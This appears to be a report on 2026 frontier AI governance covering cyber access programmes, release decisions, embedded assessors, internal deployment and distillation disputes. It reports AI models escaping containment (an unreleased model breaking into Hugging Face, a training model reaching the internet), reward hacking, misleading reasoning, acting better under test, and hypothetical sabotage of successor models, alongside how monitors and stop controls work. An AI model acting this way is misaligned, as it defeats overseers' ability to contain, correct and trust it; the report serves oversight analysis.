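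### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. The company also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

The programme grew quickly. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers and the first of its separately trained models, GPT-5.4-Cyber. This model refused less often and could analyse finished software for flaws or hostile behaviour without the source code. OpenAI also gave it to CAISI and AISI to test its abilities and safeguards.

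OpenAI has released each later cyber model to a narrow group first.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Preview in May, update in June | Selected defenders; about 30 partners for the update |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Members of Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | A few Daybreak Red customers with separate approval |

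OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the May preview, and CyberMaterial gives the figure of 30 partners.

The latest model shows why OpenAI was cautious. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Each exploit could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Shao reports that a similar study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI promised to open the model to all Red customers over the following weeks.

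The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, has become less useful for the newest models. In August, it loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading model for cyber work. By the end of November, it still did so for that model, as well as for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But Blue users outside an organisation with Red approval got ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, and all Blue users got them on GPT-6.2 Astra. However, OpenAI said in November that it was extending early tests of Astra to more organisations and individual researchers through Blue, so some of them may have had more access than the general rules allowed.

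### Anthropic's programmes for security and biology

Anthropic ran two cyber programmes for six months. Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The original Cyber Verification Program was open to applications, but covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. It was free and had a single level of access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude's filters one morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. Honest users need approval this fast, but it leaves little time to check more than an applicant's name and record.

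In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised to extend the programme to Mythos. The company merged the two programmes on 6 October, creating the current three tiers and moving Glasswing's members into the highest. By then, Glasswing's partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and counts flaws found rather than fixed, but it suggests vetted users made heavy use of their access.

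Biologists apply for advanced capabilities in Mythos 5.2 through a separate program, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a verified penetration tester who asks about a virus meets the same biology safeguards as anyone else. This separation makes sense because security credentials don't show that someone can handle pathogens responsibly, and a wrong approval could do more lasting damage in biology. But strict filters also deny useful help to legitimate scientists. Anthropic reports scores only for Mythos on some tasks, including designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common step in developing drugs.

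### How far the two companies have converged

In April the companies described their approaches very differently. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners itself. OpenAI said it wanted to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers".

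The contrast was weaker than it sounded, because OpenAI offered broad access to ordinary models with looser safeguards but limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted groups. AppSec Santa says OpenAI tightened access to that model on 30 April, and quotes a TechCrunch headline accusing the company of copying a policy it had criticised. But OpenAI had announced a limited release from the start. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both companies as moving towards selective access, and warned that they were helping to decide which defenders could use the best tools.

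Anthropic has since replaced much of its hand-picking with published requirements and opened its strongest models to applicants it had never approached. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened access to its most capable systems. In August it said that approved individuals could have either Daybreak tier, but by the end of November it accepted applications for the Red tier only from organisations, with some exceptions for individuals.

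An independent researcher may now get more from Anthropic, which began with a closed list, than from OpenAI. Anthropic offers verified individuals Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access, though not for writing exploits. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives the same person looser safeguards on several older models, but the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both companies still rely heavily on judgement. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. OpenAI weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which no identity check can measure and probably favours large, well-known firms. Neither set of rules gives the number of applicants admitted or refused,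 so a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the company applied its criteria consistently.

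## Decisions inside the company and models kept for internal use

Both companies have published criteria for choosing which customers may use their strongest models. Only a few senior people decide whether to release a model. Directors, trustees, outside experts and ordinary staff may examine that decision, but most of them can't stop it.

### Anthropic's executives, board and trustees

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft each Risk Report, the regular assessment of the dangers from Anthropic's models, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development and release can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement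 between the two, and the RSO works in a company that the chief executive runs.

The Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after the two executives have approved it, and can then comment on it. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 as a group of trustees who own no shares in the company and can elect some of its directors. The Board could also overrule or dismiss the chief executive, as any board can, but that is far more drastic than refusing to sign a report.

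Anthropic's Board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of rivals' models, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A veto makes sense here because any developer in a race can use its rivals' models to justify releasing its own.

The veto has two weaknesses. First, someone must decide whether the comparison played a "major role", and interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties. Second, Risk Reports do not accompany each launch. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the Board or the Trust to vote on it. The RSO approves individual releases, so the trustees could refuse to approve a report on a model that customers had already used for months.

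The Trust has more influence over outside review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the Board, but the Trust must approve the choice. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust can also demand a review of any Risk Report. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the RSO, the Board and the Trust can each declare that the omissions meet this second condition.

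Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the executives have approved the report, so public criticism may come five weeks or more after the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete future reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report, though reviewers could still only comment.

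Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can go to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO, and they can take a complaint about the RSO to a Board member. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it and update the Board every quarter. It must promptly tell the Board about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk, but it can decide whether to tell the public. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, which makes it harder for the company to hide a problem in the parts it removes from the public version.

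About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The procedures can change quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must be consulted but has no veto.

### OpenAI's review points

OpenAI reorganised its checks after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety review between stages covers both the model and its safeguards, and a model that fails stays at its current stage.

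During research, OpenAI keeps a new model isolated from the internet and monitors everything it produces, because the company cannot yet rely on training alone to make a model behave safely. Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it follows its developers' intentions and whether monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay past programming sessions to see what the new model would have done. Before external release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes the results and reviews again the alarms the model set off during internal use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

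On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system also now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This second change matters more, because the central control would have helped little if people had still needed two hours to give the order.

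Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence for a release. The group receives one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or narrower access, and it promises to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group can delay a release by asking for more evidence, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision and may go ahead against its advice.

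OpenAI's leaders answer to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee is therefore the strongest check on the leaders' decisions, although the leaders control much of the information it receives.

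Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, ask for a summary of a model's test results or propose that the company publish an account of a safety incident. If people disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, contains a firmer rule. If the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. The company must also record why it accepted the risk and what would invalidate that reasoning, which gives an investigator something to check later. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the rule blocks only releases that the company considers too dangerous.

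### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators write them. The developer must state the conclusion, show how each piece of evidence supports it and address the ways it could be wrong, whereas a list of test scores leaves readers to work out what the scores prove.

For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot damage company systems during training. It could support this with evidence that the model lacks access to those systems, that monitors catch attempts to gain access, and that staff can stop the model in time. The reviewer can challenge each piece of evidence. If the monitors missed half the attempts in a test, the argument fails unless the other protections are strong enough on their own.

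OpenAI proposed in September to require such documents during frontier training, which would provide a much earlier check than a release review. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard. Unlike an aircraft between its safety assessment and first flight, a model may gain new abilities during the training that the document is meant to cover.

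A safety case can block training only if someone has the authority to reject it. If the team that wants to continue training also judges the safety case, it mainly records that team's confidence.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic had already made a similar promise. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

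| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
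| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

The assessors can see material that earlier outside testers could not. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists at least one unreleased model, the models' unedited reasoning, many records of past training and testing, and safety case documents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes a plan to check whether models tried to undermine controls while OpenAI's staff were using the models.

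OpenAI keeps considerable control over the work. It must approve the staff Transluce sends. It decides whether to grant more access and can remove confidential information from the final report. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can, however, publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee.

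*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research's work with OpenAI. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

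Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Access to employees matters because assessors can't ask for records of a problem they don't know about, but a worried engineer might mention it in conversation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from definitively answering its main questions.

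OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Those are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

None of the four organisations can block or delay a release. The most they can do is bring a problem to the Safety and Security Committee, which has that power.

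### Google DeepMind and the checks compared

Google DeepMind publishes less about who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that developers' policies share, but the level of detail varies widely. Governance was Google DeepMind's weakest area in the scores from Stelling and colleagues, and the company scored far below Anthropic and OpenAI on it.

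Under the February 2025 version of the company's framework, a model that reaches one of its thresholds can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the model's safety case adequate. The framework lists several internal councils as examples, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, but doesn't specify which one decides. On paper, such a council can block a release, but outsiders don't know which executives would have to agree or whether a council has ever refused.

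| Company | Person or body | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO | Block |
| Anthropic | Board and Trust, ordinary Risk Report | Comment after approval |
| Anthropic | Board and Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | Withhold approval of the report, possibly after launch |
| Anthropic | Outside reviewers | Comment |
| Anthropic | Staff who report a breach | Start an investigation |
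| OpenAI | Company leaders | Block |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Delay by asking for tests; otherwise recommend |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, with the full board | Delay |
| OpenAI | Embedded assessors | Comment, and take concerns to the committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Block general release of a model past a threshold |

The executives with the clearest power to block a release also run the business that would profit from it. They sometimes use that power, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The arrangement is weakest when they are confident in a wrong decision, because most of the people who might notice the mistake can only advise them.

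### Why an unreleased model is still dangerous

The model that caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a decision to withhold it from general release would not have prevented that damage. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling.

Withholding a model from the public prevents criminals there from misusing it. But staff continue to use it, often with fewer restrictions than customers would have. A model deployed internally at OpenAI can reach the internet, employees' messages, and the company's source code and computer infrastructure. Developers also let models run experiments and write code with little human attention to each step. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, too many for anyone to read all their work as it happened.

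A faulty model inside an AI company could also affect later models. Anthropic considers this the most likely near-term route to sabotage with catastrophic consequences. A model with hidden aims might alter the training data for its successor or weaken the tests meant to detect such aims. If the successor passed those tests, the company might release it believing it was safe.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers usually arrive too late to catch problems with internal use. They have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model for months. Testing the final version also reveals little about the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Records of ordinary work are especially valuable because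 some models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

Another danger is that someone who controls a model much stronger than any outside the company may use it to gain power or money. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate research, developers limit what their own employees, including the chief executive, can do with them. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. It does plan to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

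Internal use also has benefits. Staff who work with a model for several weeks may find faults that a short test would miss, and researchers need access to study how to control it. The dangers of internal use justify supervision, but a total ban would prevent a company from finding out whether its model was safe.

OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Every request from an employee or an automated system adds to this overhead, which gives a company under pressure a reason to monitor less.

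The written rules cover internal models less fully than released ones. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. Its Risk Reports must include any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. These rules require disclosure but don't prevent the company from using the model in the meantime. The 30 days start when Anthropic itself judges that the danger has increased, which may be well after its staff began using the model.

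OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to agents that are a large advance even if they remain inside the company, but only models at the Critical level need full safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get around human oversight.

### The gap between internal and public models

By November, employees were worried about the difference between the models their companies sold and the ones they used internally. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

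The sources described two technical causes. More capable models find more ways to earn rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning. The strongest models also show less of their reasoning, and some give a misleading account of it, so people who read it may miss the models' real plans. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

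The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. Two dozen people are also too few to show what most employees at two large companies believe. Their account is still consistent with what the companies have disclosed, including the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither company denied the account. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

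Axios's sources called the internal models "far more powerful" than the public ones, but Axios gave no measurement. Outsiders can more easily measure how long Anthropic had a private advantage than how large it was. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview more than three months before ordinary customers got a model of that class.

Companies could publish a measure of the gap between their internal and public models without releasing the internal ones. One option is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in four each time has a perplexity of 4. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has released perplexity figures for its models over time. Comparing models on the same text would show whether an internal model was pulling ahead, but it would be weak evidence of whether that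 model could break into a computer or deceive its users.

The gap may now grow, because Anthropic's staff can keep improving models during its pause on general releases. According to Mills, some people want to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and sell products built with them. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also give a few firms abilities that nobody else had and leave fewer outsiders able to find the models' faults.

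### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun experimenting with a modest limit on its own use of new models. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make later models more powerful. The wait applies only to that research, so staff can test the model's safety from the first day.

The 14-day wait will do little to slow AI development. Suppose a new model makes researchers 20% faster. During the wait they do 14 days' work with the old model, when they could have done the equivalent of 16.8 with the new one. They can make up the missing 2.8 days' work in a little over two days once they have the new model. Even if it doubled their speed, the wait would set them back only a week.

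The two-week period gives the developer a chance to find a fault before the model can affect its successors. That is enough time to run many automated tests and review how the model behaves in less sensitive work. It is probably too short for outside assessors, since Apollo's current project needs four months and Transluce's needs six weeks. The period could also end before the public learns that the model exists. If Anthropic recognised a much greater danger on the day it started using a model, it could begin capabilities research 16 days before it had to publish an analysis.

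The announced condition is currently only a number of days, so a company could respond to an alarming result by simply waiting out the fortnight. The experiment would protect more if the model also had to pass specified tests before the wait ended.

### Research with released models only

A much stricter proposal would let AI companies use only publicly released models for their own research. A company could still build and test a stronger model, but it would have to give the public access to that model before using it to help develop the next one.

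The rule would stop a company from gaining a private advantage by repeatedly using secret models to build stronger secret models while everyone outside judged progress by an old product. Independent researchers could examine every model used to help build its successor, and customers would report faults that the company's own staff had missed or chosen to ignore. Legislators would also know what the technology could do.

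But the rule would give companies a strong reason to release dangerous models. If it had applied in April, Anthropic would have lost its best research tool by withholding Mythos Preview. Companies would lose the most by withholding their most capable models, which are also the ones that might do the most harm if released. A rule meant to make companies careful about internal use could therefore lead them to give millions of people access to the same dangerous models.

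Supporters might answer that a company could release a version with strong safeguards, as Anthropic later did with Claude Fable 5. This helps only when such safeguards exist, and it leaves open which version the researchers may use. If they can use the unrestricted one, outsiders still have not examined the model that does the research, but the public version's filters may block the security and biology work that safety researchers need to do.

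It would also be hard to say what counts as "research." A company has to use a model to find out whether it is safe, so the rule would need an exemption for safety work. But training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful, and a company could label much of its ordinary research as safety work.

The objection about dangerous releases defeats the simple form of the rule. A better version would require a model to pass an outside examination before the company used it for capabilities research, whether or not the company ever released it. The company would then gain nothing by rushing the release. The examiners would need enough access to reach a conclusion, the power to make the company wait, and the right to publish what they found about unreleased models. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does not let Transluce delay the company's use of a model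 or publish findings about unreleased ones.

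## Restrictions aimed at competitors

A rule that allowed AI research only with released models would restrict a developer's own staff, but the limits developers have actually placed on AI research mostly restrict outsiders, especially companies that want to build competing models. Developers defend some of these limits as safety measures and others as ordinary business, and one limit can serve both purposes. For example, if a developer refuses to let a rival use a strong model to speed up the rival's training software, it delays the rival's next product and any dangers that product would bring. Those dangers may be serious if the rival is careless, or smaller than those of the developer's own products if the rival is more careful.

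### Terms of service

The simplest restriction is a clause in the contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training a competing system without permission, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its restriction is standard across the industry (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

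A contract binds only the people who accept it. A developer can close a customer's account or sue for breach, but it has much less power over someone who trains a model on answers that other people have posted online. The clause also applies equally to competitors with excellent safeguards and those with none.

### Claude Fable 5 and AI development

Anthropic built part of this ban into Claude Fable 5. When the model launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page system card that it would make the model less effective on requests related to developing frontier language models. The examples were building pretraining pipelines, building systems that spread training across many machines, and designing AI chips. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

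Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's own answers to requests about AI development without telling users, although Fable's hacking and biology filters notified users when they rerouted a request. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, describes the methods as rewriting the query and steering the model (altering its internal activity while it runs).

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* separates two complaints that critics often combined, that Anthropic was withholding its best capabilities from AI researchers and that it was doing so secretly. The secrecy could do its own harm, because a researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may abandon a good idea, and other customers may wonder whether their own bad results were intentional. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that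 it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

Anthropic dropped the secrecy the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and launch it sooner, with few false alarms. This is plausible, but it applies equally to the hacking and biology filters, which Anthropic had made visible from the start.

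According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the current Fable models still pass a narrow set of AI-development requests to a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5, and notify the user. The set includes writing low-level software for "certain non-standard chips". That fits another reason Anthropic gave in June, to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

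Anthropic has given two reasons for the limit. In the system card, it wrote that it was worried about speeding up developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but lack "commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, defines the hacking and biology blocks by the harm a request could enable, but defines the AI-development block by whether a request could help build "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. Both reasons may be sincere, but the guide gives only the commercial one.

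### What distillation transfers

A competitor can also learn from a model without asking it for help with AI development. In distillation, the competitor trains its own "student" model on the "teacher" model's answers to many ordinary questions.

In classic distillation, the student model learns the probability that the teacher model assigns to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "rain" 60%, "snow" 30% and "hail" 10%, the student trains on all three numbers. A customer of a hosted model usually receives only the chosen word, so the student needs more examples to learn the same preferences. Written reasoning partly makes up for this because it includes the steps to an answer. Anthropic therefore blocks requests that try to extract Claude's full reasoning and offers summaries instead. This makes copying harder, but it also gives honest users less material for checking how the model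 reached a conclusion.

Training on another model's answers can require little data. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

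The student learns skills that appear in the teacher's answers, such as solving a type of problem or planning a programming task. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or training data, and it can't learn abilities that the teacher never displays. A smaller student may lack the capacity to match the teacher across all subjects. Distillation therefore can't reproduce a leading model in full, and the developer still needs computing power to train and run the student. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on the method could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

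### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which could look like ordinary heavy use.

On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The three US security agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object that the companies broke the terms of use, evaded regional bans and made distillation the "core" of their development strategy.

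Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list the models they claim DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These problems do not disprove the central accusation, but they make the lists weaker evidence of how much each company copied.

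China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to similar charges in July, calling them baseless and a "double standard" and claiming that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). People's Daily described distillation as a normal technical and commercial practice (*Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic*, 2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

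The two sides agree that distillation is common and mainly dispute whether it is allowed and how much it matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Moonshot's Kimi models offer some evidence for each view. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5. The Commerce Ministry argues that such short gaps between American and Chinese releases count against the accusation. A gap that short makes it unlikely that Fable's answers shaped most of Kimi's training, but a few weeks is enough for a final round of training on several thousand examples.

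Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW, but did badly at writing browser exploits in government tests. Distillation from Fable could produce this pattern, because Fable's filters send exploit requests to a weaker model, so anyone copying its answers would miss its best work on exploits. But a company with fewer chips might get the same result by concentrating on everyday skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and direct copying is unlikely to explain this because only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. The evidence supports distillation as a real shortcut, but not Washington's claim that it is the main cause. To measure how much distillation contributes, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results.

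### Measures against copying

American developers have begun to cooperate against distillation. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI confirmed sharing information about the practice with other companies through an industry forum. US officials estimated that distillation cost American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profits, so the companies would have a financial reason to cooperate even if copied models were harmless.

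The agencies advise developers to look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also suggest that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for secretly weakening answers to a different group of users. Altered answers may be fair to someone copying a model, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get them too, and would have no reason to appeal because they hadn't been told. If the developer closed the account or refused openly, that customer could at least complain.

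### Companies under Chinese control

Developers also refuse customers because of where they are or who owns them. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell, including China, even if the customer operates elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It added that they could use Claude to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied firms.

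There is some evidence of a military risk. MyJoyOnline reports that a Reuters review of papers compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found that researchers linked to China's armed forces widely use distillation. But an ownership rule is a crude way to reduce that risk, because it excludes a Chinese-owned shop that wants help with customer emails and does little to stop a determined laboratory from buying access through a middleman. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies get around regional bans through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

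### Ng's warning and the developers' answer

Andrew Ng, who led the Google Brain research team, thinks restrictions on rivals will also drive away customers. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026), he accepts limits on hacking and bioweapons but objects to the ban on using Fable 5 to build competing language models. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. He also points out that Anthropic benefited from open research, including the Google paper that introduced the design behind modern language models.

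Ng's main argument is that a business has reason to replace a supplier that can suddenly decide which work its product will support. Fable 5 launched with a compulsory 30-day data retention policy as well as the limit on AI research, and Ng thinks such changes made developers doubt every proprietary supplier. He expects governments to reach the same conclusion, particularly after US export restrictions led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off worldwide. He compares this with chips, where American limits on sales pushed China to invest more in its own industry.

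The argument is strongest for companies that train models. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI wouldn't help them, because OpenAI's terms contain a similar restriction, so open-weight models are the obvious alternative. Most customers will never trigger a filter that affects 3 requests in 10,000, but they may still worry about what the supplier will restrict next.

Developers and the US government answer that a copied model lacks the original's safeguards. *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports a White House warning to this effect. The technical point is sound because distillation doesn't copy safeguard classifiers, which run outside the teacher model. The student might learn the teacher's refusals, but only if the student's developer leaves them in the training data.

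This is a better argument against careless developers than against distillation. A developer can build its own classifiers for a distilled model, or leave them out of a model it trained without copying anyone. Distillation adds to the danger only by helping a careless developer reach a dangerous capability sooner. It is also not a reason to stop a rival with good safeguards from learning from Claude.

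### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would gain much more than someone who distilled the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so anyone who stole the public model would also have the restricted one, without filters. The thief could run it immediately, without training a student model.

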